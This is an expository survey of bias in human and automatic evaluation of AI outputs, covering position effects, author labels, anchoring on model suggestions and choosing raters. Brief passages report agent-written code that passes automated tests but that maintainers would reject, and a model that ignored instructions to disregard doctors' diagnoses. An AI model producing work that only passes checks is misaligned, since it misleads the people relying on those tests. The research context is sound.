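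*The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* suggests a simpler cause, which is that people give too little weight to what they already believe each time they see new evidence. Participants watched someone draw eight beads from a hidden box and, after each bead, estimated which box it was. They thought a box more likely when the beads favouring it came late than when the same beads came early.

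Clues and beads are much simpler than chatbot answers, and a rater with both answers on screen can look back at the first. Raters also bring expectations, which change the reference point $R$. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, had 723 people judge a contest about five hidden sticks. One contestant wanted the judge to believe that the sticks averaged more than five inches, and the other that they averaged less. Each could reveal one stick.

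About two-thirds of the participants expected contestants to show their best evidence. When these participants saw weak evidence, such as a six-inch stick from the contestant arguing for long sticks, their average belief in that contestant's side fell to 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral. Participants with other expectations stayed at 50.1 on average. It was sensible to lower their belief, since a contestant with a better stick would have shown it. For the same reason, a persuasive answer that opens with a weak argument may gain nothing from being shown first.

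### What researchers have measured in people

*Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) has the clearest measurement on AI answers. In the study, 94 crowd workers rated pairs of chatbot answers to 100 prompts. Half read the answers and half listened to them. The two answers in each pair always came one after the other, in counterbalanced order. Raters moved a slider from 1 to 100 without seeing the number, and they could reread or replay the answers.

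The answer that came second scored about 2.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 4.7), and the effect did not differ significantly between reading and listening. The belief-adjustment model would predict this recency effect for two decent answers, but the effect is small. When raters called a pair a tie, their scores differed by 3 to 4 points on average. When they named a winner, the scores differed by 28 points for listeners and 42 for readers. A shift of 2.6 points could therefore decide a close comparison but would rarely reverse a clear one.

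Larger datasets are harder to interpret. The annotators in *HelpSteer2-Preference* also favoured the second answer, by a margin of 5.1%. The researchers suggest recency as one explanation, but stronger models may also have written more of the second answers. Annotators in *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) leaned the other way. On four of five criteria, those who had a preference chose answer A 58% to 64% of the time. Only one annotator judged each pair before a review, so these figures can't separate a preference for position A from the quality of the answers shown there.

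*PARIKSHA* (2024), an evaluation of chatbots in several languages, repeated 10% of its comparisons with the answers swapped. Human verdicts were over 90% consistent on average. If position had decided a verdict, swapping the answers would have changed it, so position can't have decided many of these comparisons. Repeating pairs can overstate consistency, though, if raters remember what they chose.

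Two studies from outside AI also found little effect of order. In *Interactive and Iterative Peer Assessment* (2022), students graded each other's projects one at a time, then chose between projects they had given the same grade. An order effect should be easiest to see in these close choices, but the students favoured neither earlier nor later projects more than chance would predict.

*False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (2016) tested individual crowd workers for position bias as they compared how hard two texts were to read. It flagged only 6 of 346 workers, four who favoured the left and two who favoured the right. In a separate task with images, one worker chose the left image 96 times out of 96, presumably without looking. The method can detect a strong bias like this, but the text workers made only about 23 comparisons each, which is too few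 to reveal a slight bias in any one of them, even if they all shared it.

The largest effect comes from a study of AI debates, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026). Human judges were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, each of the study's four stories had a fixed speaking order, so some of the gap may come from the stories themselves.

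The evidence on human raters is limited. Position effects of a few points seem likely when people compare ordinary chatbot answers, but it's unclear whether they favor the first answer or the second. The studies also don't compare experts with crowd workers on the same pairs of answers. Philosophers' moral verdicts show order effects, which is a reason not to assume that experts would be less affected.

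### What a position effect does to a win rate

Even a modest effect can matter when two systems are close. A common way to model it uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of a choice:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{first answer chosen})}{P(\text{second answer chosen})} = d + b$$

Here $d$ is the quality of the first answer minus the quality of the second, and $b$ is the advantage an answer gets from being shown first. A negative $b$ would mean a recency effect, where the answer shown second has the advantage.

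Suppose answer A would win 60% of the time if order had no effect, so its quality advantage is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.405. If $b$, the bonus for being shown first, is 0.4, A's log-odds are 0.805 when it comes first, and it wins 69% of the time. When A comes second, the other answer gets the bonus, so A's log-odds fall to 0.005 and it wins about 50% of the time. Always showing A second would hide its lead, and always showing it first would make the lead look almost twice as large as it is.

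Showing each order equally often gives A an average win rate of 59.6%, close to the 60% it would have without the bonus. Averaging works this well only because the bonus is small. With a bonus of 2, A would win 92% of the time when shown first and 17% when shown second, for an average of 54%. That still favours the right answer, but by only 4 points over 50% instead of 10.

The loss is easier to see if position decides some pairs completely. Suppose it decides 40% of them, and A wins 75% of the rest. With balanced orders, A wins half of the pairs that position decides, so its overall share is

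$$0.6 \times 75\% + 0.4 \times 50\% = 65\%$$

The order bias is gone, but A's lead over an even split has shrunk from 25 points to 15. The organisers would need nearly three times as many judgements to detect the smaller lead.

The shrinkage can also rank systems in the wrong order. Suppose another chatbot faces the same opponent and wins 70% of the pairs that position doesn't decide. If position decides only 10% of its pairs, its overall share of wins is 68%, and it appears to beat the opponent by more than A does.

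Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, found this kind of shrinkage when reanalysing how language models chose between human and AI descriptions of the same products, research papers and films. Position decided the choice for 40% of items in the median run, and for between 8% and 84% across all runs. Excluding those items changed the share of choices favouring the AI text by an average of 14.5 percentage points.

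One remedy is to count a win only if the same answer wins in both orders, and otherwise call a tie, as Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) did in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. In the example with 40%, A would have 45% wins, 15% losses and 40% ties, so a reader could see that A won three-quarters of the decided pairs. The ties may still include fragile preferences, however, and A might not have the same advantage in those pairs. Żatuchin recommends recording the position in every trial and modelling its effect, instead of removing the affected items.

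Zheng and colleagues developed their rule for automatic graders, which often have stronger position effects than the human studies suggest for people. Mikhailov and colleagues tested twelve language models from 2024 and 2025 as graders. Swapping the answers left 64.8% of verdicts unchanged on average, and about 87% for the best model. The models chose whichever answer came first in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second in 4.2%. *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026) found that the answer shown first won on 72% of questions with one grader and 59% with another. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) reports differences of 10 to 15 percentage points between orders for one model that grades speech. A grader can also be inconsistent without favouring either position on average, as Qwen3-32B was in the tests by Mikhailov and colleagues, where it changed almost a third of its verdicts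 when the answers were swapped.

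## Author labels and machine suggestions seen before judging

A rating screen may show information besides the answers, such as an author's name, a previous rater's score or a model's suggested label. Psychologists have studied the influence of such information for about fifty years. Some of their findings have held up very well in later experiments, while others have mostly failed to replicate.

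### Which cues change judgements

Anchoring is the tendency of people's judgments to shift toward a number or verdict they saw beforehand. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes the classic experiment, in which Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who saw the wheel stop at 10 guessed 25%, while those who saw it stop at 65 guessed 45%.

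Social priming is the more surprising claim that a cue irrelevant to the question can change what people think or do, for example that reading words about old age makes them walk more slowly.

*Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) reports the Many Labs project, which repeated anchoring and priming experiments with 6,344 people in 36 samples. To test anchoring, the researchers gave people a number that was clearly too high or too low before asking for an estimate, such as the population of Chicago. To test priming, they put a faint picture of banknotes behind a web page, or showed photographs with American flags, and then asked about people's political views. They also showed people a quotation attributed to either George Washington or Osama bin Laden and asked how far they agreed with it.

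The effect size $d$ is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. The last column converts $d$ into the approximate chance that a randomly chosen person from one group gives a higher answer than a randomly chosen person from the other, so 50% means no effect.

| What people saw first | Original $d$ | Replication $d$ | Chance of a higher answer |
|---|---|---|---|
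| A number that was too high or too low | 0.93 | 1.17 to 2.42 | 80% to 96% |
| A liked or disliked author's name | Unknown | 0.32 | 59% |
| American flags (US samples) | 0.50 | 0.03 | 51% |
| Faint banknotes behind the page | 0.80 | −0.02 | 49% |

All four anchoring questions produced a significant effect in every sample, whereas the flags and banknotes did nothing measurable.

Later replications of social priming have had similar results. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) identified 70 close replications. Twelve of the 18 that involved an original author succeeded. None of the 52 by independent teams did, and the average effect in those 52 was almost exactly zero. A large 2023 meta-analysis had concluded that the effect was real. Mac Giolla and colleagues reply that a meta-analysis is affected by the biases of the studies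 it combines, and that statistical corrections for those biases are imperfect.

One of the failed findings came from a task that closely resembles rating. In 1979, Srull and Wyer reported that people who had just read hostile material judged a man in a short story to be more hostile. McCarthy, Gervais and colleagues (2021) put that effect at about 3 points on a scale from 0 to 10 in *A Multi-Site Collaborative Study of the Hostile Priming Effect*. When many laboratories repeated the experiment for the *Registered Replication Report on Srull* (2018), they found no effect large enough to detect routinely. These failures aren't evidence against threshold priming, in which a run of poor documents raises later scores, because the poor documents show the rater what the material is like.

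Developers therefore have little reason to worry about a background picture or a faint logo on the rating page, which are the same kind of cue as the banknotes. Even anchoring is weaker when the number is unrelated to the question. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, found a large average effect, but a smaller one or none for random numbers, numbers that people happened to see, and numbers that measured something else. So a previous rater's score of 87 for the same answer would probably influence a rater, but a progress bar that reads "87 of 100" probably wouldn't.

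Professional experience does not remove anchoring. The textbook chapter *Anchoring effect* describes an experiment in which trial judges, who averaged more than 15 years' experience, gave sentences that depended on what the prosecutor had demanded. Organisers also can't easily pick out resistant raters. Röseler, Weber and colleagues, in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, analysed over 50,000 estimates and concluded that existing measures of a person's susceptibility to anchoring are unreliable.

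### Human and AI labels

An author's name is relevant to the text, and the Many Labs quotation shows that names can shift opinions. For AI outputs, the most important label is whether a person or a machine wrote the text. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) asked crowd workers to compare human and AI versions of three kinds of text: encyclopedia introductions, news summaries and persuasive paragraphs. The AI versions came from GPT-4o, Claude 2 and a small Llama model. One group saw no labels, another saw true labels, and a third saw swapped labels, with AI text marked "Human Generated" and human text marked "AI Generated". Three workers judged each pair in each condition, giving 16,200 judgements.

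Without labels, workers did no better than chance at identifying the human-written introductions and persuasive paragraphs, and they guessed right 57% of the time for summaries. They slightly preferred the AI versions.

*The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) used the same three conditions to study literary style. The human texts came from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells one story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. GPT-4 rewrote the story in 30 of those styles, such as a sonnet or Cockney dialect. Each of 556 participants compared five pairs and chose the version in each pair that better matched the style. The researchers randomised which version appeared on the left. They also gave the same task to 13 AI models.

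| Share choosing the human text | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductions (Zhu and colleagues) | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% |
| News summaries (Zhu and colleagues) | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% |
| Persuasive paragraphs (Zhu and colleagues) | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% |
| Literary styles, human raters (Haverals and Martin) | 44.7% | 52.2% | 38.5% |
| Literary styles, AI raters (Haverals and Martin) | 50.6% | 70.2% | 35.9% |

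In every row, raters moved towards whichever text carried the human label. Zhu and colleagues report a relative preference of "over 30%" for text labelled as human. For the introductions, the human text's share rose from 48.8% to 64.8%, an increase of 16 percentage points, or about a third. The gap between true and swapped labels was 32 to 37 points in their study, but only 13.7 points for the human raters in Haverals and Martin's.

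The swapped labels make these experiments convincing. Raters shifted towards AI text labelled as human just as readily as towards human text with its true label, so they were responding to the label. If they had seen only true labels, their shift towards the human text could have meant that the label helped them notice real merits.

A label affects raters much like a favourable position on the screen, and it can be counterbalanced in the same way. For the literary styles, human raters averaged 45.4% across true and swapped labels, close to the 44.7% they gave with no labels. Hiding the labels is easier and doesn't require deceiving anyone.

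Haverals and Martin conclude that AI raters are 2.5 times as biased as people. That holds for their own participants, but Zhu and colleagues' crowd workers were about as biased as the AI raters. The studies' tasks and participants differed too much to say why. Labels may influence raters less when they match a named style than when they choose the more readable paragraph.

The literary labels also named the writers, as "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4", so some participants may have been deferring to a famous author. The bias remained with the plainer labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", but Haverals and Martin tested those labels only on AI models.

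Hiding the author label does not stop raters from guessing who wrote a text. Zhu and colleagues asked their blind group to guess which text was human before choosing the better one, so even those workers had authorship in mind. Raters can also recognise AI prose without a label, as some of the trained writers who judged literary imitations probably did.

### Suggestions from a model

Developers and researchers increasingly have a language model label texts first and then ask people to check the labels. The model's label is the strongest kind of anchor because it is a possible answer to the same question the rater has to answer.

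Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, tested how machine suggestions affected four experts in international policy. The experts read transcripts of interviews about AI policy in India and decided which of 20 topics each paragraph covered. Each expert labelled one transcript alone and another with GPT-4's labels already in place. Agreement with GPT-4, measured by kappa, averaged 43.9% without its suggestions and 71.5% with them. It was higher with suggestions for every expert and every transcript. The three experts whose times were usable also worked more than twice as fast on average with suggestions.

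Choi and colleagues conclude that the suggestions anchored and biased the experts. The experiment shows that the suggestions changed the labels, but it can't show that the labels got worse, because nobody had an independent set of correct labels to check against. GPT-4 may have suggested topics that a tired expert would have missed.

An earlier stage of the same study gives better evidence of harm. Two experts drew up a list of topics from scratch, and two started from GPT-4's list of 22. The pair working from scratch produced a combined list of 27 topics. The other pair ended up with 12, because they mostly merged or deleted GPT-4's topics and added few of their own. All four experts then agreed on a final list of 20 topics, five of which, including policing and surveillance, had no counterpart in GPT-4's list. Suggestions may therefore do more harm by omitting topics than by including wrong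 ones, since a reader can reject a wrong topic but nothing prompts them to add a missing one. With only two experts in each condition, though, some of the difference may be due to the individuals.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (*Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, 2025) ran a much larger experiment, in which 410 crowd workers labelled 200 quotes from community conversations in New York about Covid and vaccines, using a list of 20 themes. Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Workers who saw no suggestions chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had picked, while those who saw GPT-4's suggestions chose 81% to 87%, depending on how the page presented them. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI did not noticeably reduce this effect.

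The suggestions changed what a researcher would have learned from the conversations. The theme "basing decisions on data" was one of the rarest without them, with 4 quotes, but had 19 with them and tied for second among people's personal motivations. Workers who saw suggestions felt more confident but spent longer on each quote than the unassisted group, perhaps because they also had to rate the suggestions.

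Schroeder and colleagues then used each set of labels to grade GPT-4. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, it scored 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the labels it had influenced. Llama's score rose by a similar amount when workers had seen its suggestions. Some suggestions may have improved the labels, because the themes were subjective and unassisted workers often disagreed. But the higher score is still misleading, because any GPT-4 mistake that workers copied became part of the answer key and counted in its favour.

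Seeing suggestions first also makes agreement between raters misleading. The share of GPT-4's suggestions that all five workers endorsed was 8% when they hadn't seen the suggestions and 38% when the page highlighted them in advance. The workers who saw the highlights had a source in common, like the two raters who had both learned the shadow story about the Moon.

### Radiologists and doctors

Medicine offers a clearer test because researchers often know the right answer. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggestion that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had written it themselves. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

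| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings without a wrong suggestion | Correct ratings with one |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The groups were almost equally accurate on their own, so their skill at reading mammograms doesn't explain why the most experienced group resisted bad advice better. That group still got more than half of the cases with bad advice wrong.

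*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a similar pattern with brain scans. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. For very experienced readers, it stayed at 63%. Each group made only 30 readings per condition, so the lack of change among very experienced readers could be partly due to chance.

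Experience seems to help radiologists judge machine suggestions more than it helped the philosophers who judged trolley cases. Radiologists can check a suggestion against the image, and many later find out whether a diagnosis was right, feedback that philosophers lack.

In radiology, according to the guide *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, an AI system is a "concurrent reader" if its findings are visible while the radiologist examines the scan, and a "second reader" if they appear afterwards. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists’ Assessment*, a systematic review of lung scans, found two studies that compared these two orders. Radiologists detected about 2 percentage points more of the nodules when the AI came second, but took longer. This fits the idea that looking first without help keeps a radiologist searching in places the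 AI hasn't marked.

A trial with a language model found no such advantage for going second. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 doctors written cases based on real patients. One group saw the diagnoses of a customised GPT-4 before giving their own. The other group answered first, then saw GPT-4's diagnoses and could revise their answers. Other doctors, who didn't know which group an answer came from, graded the diagnoses, the reasoning and the proposed next steps.

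Doctors scored 75% without AI, 82% when AI came second and 85% when it came first. The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

The most likely reason that seeing the AI's answer first did not hurt the doctors, even if they anchored on it, is that the AI was better than they were. It scored 87% working alone, so a doctor who moved towards its answer usually improved. Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists did badly because the researchers measured what happened when the advice was wrong.

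The AI also anchored on the doctors' diagnoses, despite instructions to ignore them. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them first, and 3% of the time when it hadn't. In the group where the AI was supposed to give an independent second opinion, it often partly repeated the doctor's, which may be one reason that group did no better. A developer could prevent this by giving the model the case without the doctor's answer.

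### Revising error marks in translations

Professional translators can also benefit from seeing earlier judgments. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) gave translators news texts with errors already marked and asked them to delete, change or add marks. The existing marks were the translator's own, a colleague's or those of one of two AI systems, and the translators didn't know which.

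| Source of the earlier marks | Kept unchanged | Deleted | New marks per 100 earlier ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same translator | 81–83% | 10–11% | 30–41 |
| A colleague | 62–67% | 21–25% | 55–59 |
| An AI system | 48% | 25–29% | 174–202 |

The ranges cover Chinese to English and English to German. The translators added about two marks for every one the AI had made, whereas the policy experts added few topics to GPT-4's list. The AI systems had marked far fewer errors than people usually do, so their marks were obviously incomplete. The translators also marked errors regularly in their jobs, so they had their own standard.

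To see whether translators trusted the earlier marks too much, Riley and colleagues added false ones. They randomly chose one or two words that no translator had marked and flagged them as a major error. In the Chinese-to-English texts, translators deleted 82% of the false marks and left 13% unchanged. In the English-to-German texts, they deleted 71% and left 25% unchanged. Individual translators differed widely, and one kept 79% of the false marks.

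Riley and colleagues had no perfect set of error marks to compare with, so they measured how well separate groups of translators agreed. When two translators marked errors from scratch, they agreed on how two translations compared about 53% of the time for Chinese to English and 57% for English to German. When one had revised their own marks and the other had revised a colleague's, they agreed about 57% and 65% of the time.

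The researchers then tested whether AI suggestions brought translators closer to a standard set of marks that other translators had made and revised without AI. The suggestions raised agreement with the standard by 0.2 to 5 percentage points, with the larger gains in German. This is a much better test than measuring agreement with the AI, because the translators who set the standard had never seen its suggestions, so copying its mistakes could not have raised the score.

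The design still leaves some doubt about what caused the gain. Each translator who revised the AI's marks on a segment had already been one of the three who rated it from scratch. People who revised their own marks found many errors they had missed the first time, so some of the benefit credited to the AI may come from a second look. Testing a group that saw the AI's marks on texts they had not seen before would settle this. The time savings were small, at 12% for Chinese to English and 2% for English to German.

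### When a suggestion helps

Whether a suggestion makes raters more accurate depends on how often it is right and how they respond when it isn't. Suppose a right suggestion raises their accuracy by $G$ points and a wrong one lowers it by $L$. If a share $m$ of the suggestions are right, then raters gain overall when

$$mG > (1-m)L, \quad\text{or}\quad m > \frac{L}{L+G}$$

Wrong AI suggestions lowered the inexperienced radiologists' accuracy by 60 percentage points. If correct suggestions would have raised it from 80% to 95%, a gain of 15 points, the AI would have to be right more than 60/75 = 80% of the time to help them. The threshold is lower for the very experienced radiologists because wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by only 37 points. If correct suggestions would also have brought them to 95%, a gain of 13 points, the AI would have to be right more than 74% of the time.

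Adding raters doesn't help if they all see the same wrong suggestion. Condorcet's jury theorem implies that a majority vote is wrong more often than a single rater when each rater is usually wrong, as the inexperienced radiologists were after bad advice.

Whether raters should see machine suggestions also depends on what the ratings are for. A developer who wants a list of errors to repair can accept suggestions from any model that raises accuracy, because a few copied mistakes do limited damage. But if the goal is to measure how good a model is, raters should not see that model's own labels, however accurate, because every mistake they copy counts in its favour. Suggestions from a closely related model could cause the same problem if the two make similar mistakes.

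Most studies compare raters who saw suggestions with raters who didn't, which shows only whether the suggestions had an effect. To find out whether the effect is good, researchers need reference judgments from people who saw no suggestions, and separate results for right and wrong suggestions. Planting wrong suggestions, as Riley and colleagues did, ensures there are enough to measure.

For subjective questions with no agreed answer, researchers could adapt the idea of swapped labels by showing one group of raters one model's suggestions and another group different suggestions for the same texts. If each group moves towards the suggestions it saw, the suggestions are acting as anchors. If both groups end up with the same labels, the suggestions probably helped raters notice something that is in the text.

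When raters give their own verdict before seeing a machine suggestion, researchers can tell what each suggestion changed. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what a text reveals about its speaker, annotators saw the model's labels only after giving their own. The model's labels included some that people had missed, such as "vegetarian" for an Italian comment, "This doesn't look vegetarian!". Because the project had kept the annotators' first labels, the researchers could count this as a human omission that the model helped correct.

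## How to choose, train and schedule evaluators

A developer who wants people to rate AI outputs has to decide whom to ask, how to prepare them, and in what order to show them the outputs. All three decisions depend on what the ratings are supposed to measure, so the developer should settle that first.

### What the ratings should measure

When a child asks a chatbot why the Moon has phases, the developer may want to know whether the answer is true, whether it teaches well, or whether children like it. Anyone willing to look up the Moon's phases can check whether the answer is true. Judging how well it teaches takes someone who has taught ten-year-olds. The developer should ask children whether they like it, because an astronomer can only guess.

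*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) sorts rating tasks from objective to subjective to decide how to treat disagreement. When raters disagree about how often a name appears in a document, someone has miscounted, and the organisers should correct the error. Raters judging whether a remark is sexist draw on their own experience and beliefs, so Kraus and Kroll would keep the disagreement and study it. Many tasks fall in between because even good guidelines leave some cases unclear.

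Strict rules can produce agreement on a subjective question without answering it. Kraus and Kroll describe how researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, classified violence on television. Their raters agreed well but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a crime series full of fights.

If a machine can check the output, people have much less to judge. For example, an AI system can write a mathematical proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. People then only have to check that the system proved the right statement, which takes expertise but usually means reading only a small part of the text.

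Machines can only partly check most other work. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied changes that AI agents had made to open-source software and that had passed a benchmark's automated tests. The projects' maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, would have rejected about half of them. METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions, but the agents, unlike human programmers, could not revise their work after feedback.

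Tests can miss flaws that matter to a project's maintainer. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), from the coding company Cognition, describes a task in which a program should print all its warnings through one new function. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the function and printed the rest directly. The output looks the same for now, but if someone later changes the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line of these warnings will go there. The maintainer considered this a reason to refuse the change, but a test of what the program prints would have passed it.

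A developer can therefore use tests to check whatever a machine can check, ask professionals to judge the quality of the design, and ask users whether they like the result.

### A few experts or many crowd workers?

Experts usually make smaller errors, but crowd workers are cheaper, so a developer can afford more of them. The expected squared error of an average rating has two parts:

$$\text{error} = b^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}$$

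Here $b$ is the bias that all raters of one kind share, $s$ is the spread of their individual ratings around the group's average, and $n$ is the number of raters. Adding raters shrinks only the part that comes from the spread. The figures in the table are invented.

| Raters | Shared bias | Spread | Number | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.1 | 0.8 | 3 | 0.22 |
| Crowd workers | 0.5 | 1.0 | 20 | 0.30 |
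| Crowd workers | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1,000 | 0.25 |
| Crowd workers with less bias | 0.3 | 1.0 | 10 | 0.19 |

If crowd workers have a bias of 0.5, adding more of them can't bring the error below 0.25, so three experts always do better. But ten crowd workers with a bias of 0.3 beat the three experts and probably cost less.

When the goal is to rank systems, a bias matters only if it favours some systems over others. Crowd workers who overrate every translation by half a point still put the systems in the right order. But the crowd workers who rated translations into German were much more generous to the machine systems than to the best human translation, which affected the ranking.

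The developer can estimate the bias by asking experts to rate a random sample of the answers the crowd has rated. Suppose crowd workers give 1,000 answers an average of 4.1. On a sample of 50, the crowd averages 4.0 and the experts average 3.4, so the crowd seems to be 0.6 too generous, and the corrected average for all 1,000 is 3.5. If the difference between crowd and expert ratings has a standard deviation of 0.7 across answers, the correction has a standard error of about 0.1 (0.7/√50). This method assumes that the experts are right. It can also correct the ratings of an automatic grader.

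The number of raters also determines how reliable their average is. If one rater's reliability is $r$, the Spearman–Brown formula, already used for the readers of fiction, gives the reliability $R$ of an average of $n$ raters. Rearranging it gives the number needed for a target:

$$R = \frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r} \quad\text{and}\quad n = \frac{R(1-r)}{r(1-R)}$$

It takes 16 raters with an individual reliability of 0.2 to reach a combined reliability of 0.8, and 36 to reach 0.9. The psychiatrists who rated chatbot replies agreed most on active listening and least on boundaries. By the same calculation, reaching 0.8 would take 10 such raters for active listening and 42 for boundaries.

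However, the formula treats every difference between raters as noise. The average view of forty-two psychiatrists on whether a chatbot must say it is an AI would be stable, but a group with a different mix of views would produce a different stable average. The formula also overestimates the reliability of the average if the raters share errors, for instance because they all saw the answers in the same order.

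### Selecting raters by test

Job titles predict rating behaviour poorly. Two groups of professional translators with similar qualifications marked 0.53 and 3.37 errors per segment in the same translations. A short trial of the actual task is more informative. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a dataset of harmful reasoning by AI models, tested candidates on labels that are easy to confuse, such as admitting a risk and feigning concern about it. Eight of the 12 candidates scored above 60% and were hired.

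A test for raters should contain the faults that matter. A test for raters of science answers, for example, should mix confident wrong answers with hesitant right ones, so that a rater who judges by tone will fail. The test must also be long enough that, with a pass mark of 80%, it reliably fails a candidate who judges 60% of such answers correctly and passes one who judges 90% correctly.

| Length of test | Pass mark | Chance that the 60% candidate passes | Chance that the 90% candidate passes |
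|---|---|---|---|
| 5 answers | 4 | 34% | 92% |
| 20 answers | 16 | 5% | 96% |

Some raters pass a test and then stop trying, so organisers often hide items with known answers among the real ones. These checks work well for facts and planted errors. For questions of taste, the "known" answer is just the organisers' preference, and raters who share it will look more competent than those who don't.

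Repeated items only test whether raters agree with themselves, so they don't need a right answer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) suggests repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items. At least 20 other items should come between the two showings, and each rater should see at least 15 to 20 repeats. In the paper's example, 5% repetition adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

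Twenty repeated items can be enough to identify someone who clicks at random, but they are too few to rank careful raters. A rater who gives the same verdict both times on 80% of them could plausibly have a true consistency rate from about 60% to nearly 100%. Repeats also can't be used to detect a rater who consistently misunderstands the question, such as one who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting".

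Raters are sometimes inconsistent because the item gives them little to like or dislike. In one dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, a rater gave the same exchange scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In that exchange, a user says hello and the chatbot offers to help. An "unsure" button would let raters flag such items.

### Whose views a filter removes

Removing inconsistent raters can change the verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this on PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 crowd workers each scored the same 150 chatbot requests from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). The more consistent half of the raters gave scores 13 points higher on average. Removing inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests.

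The effect appears smaller in the appendix. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters at random and took their majority verdict. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests (11%), and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7%, which may be where the headline figure comes from.

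The measure of consistency is also open to question. Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the requests into themes, such as child harm and privacy. They divided the variation in a rater's scores within each theme by the variation in random groups of the same rater's scores, and treated a low ratio as a sign of consistency.

Suppose Ana and Ben each score four requests. Two are about children and two are about privacy, and each topic has one harmless and one harmful request.

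| Rater | Children, harmless | Children, harmful | Privacy, harmless | Privacy, harmful | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 | 90 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Ben | 10 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 1.5 |

By this measure, Ana is perfectly consistent and Ben is worse than random, even though Ben responded to what each request asked for and Ana responded only to its topic. PluriHarms deliberately contains requests at every level of harm, so the measure may often penalise raters like Ben. That would help explain why the "consistent" raters gave higher scores, since someone who considers a whole topic dangerous will score its harmless requests high too.

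The people the filter would remove do not seem to belong to one demographic group. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) found in *PluriHarms* that men, liberals and more educated people tended to give lower harm scores, and that people who had experienced more toxicity online tended to give higher ones. But these and other traits, including psychological ones, explained only about 2% of the variation in scores. Ghafouri and colleagues found that a rater's background barely predicted consistency. The filter would mostly remove people with a permissive view of harm, and a chatbot trained on the remaining ratings would probably refuse more requests.

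A developer who wants to remove unreliable raters should therefore use exact repeats and compare the removed raters' average scores with everyone else's. If the averages differ a lot, the developer should publish the results with and without the filter.

### Adjusting for strict and lenient raters

Some raters are reliable but strict. Removing them would waste good information, and leaving their scores as they are penalises whichever system they happened to rate. Rasch models, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, estimate each rater's strictness together with the quality of what they rated. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use this version for hate speech:

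$$\ln\frac{P(\text{score } k)}{P(\text{score } k-1)} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k$$

Here $\theta_n$ is how hateful comment $n$ is, and $\delta_i$ is how hateful a comment must be for raters to agree with question $i$. For example, a comment must be more hateful to be called genocidal than to be called disrespectful. The severity $\alpha_j$ is how hateful a comment must be for rater $j$ to give a higher score, and $\tau_k$ is the size of the step from score $k-1$ to score $k$.

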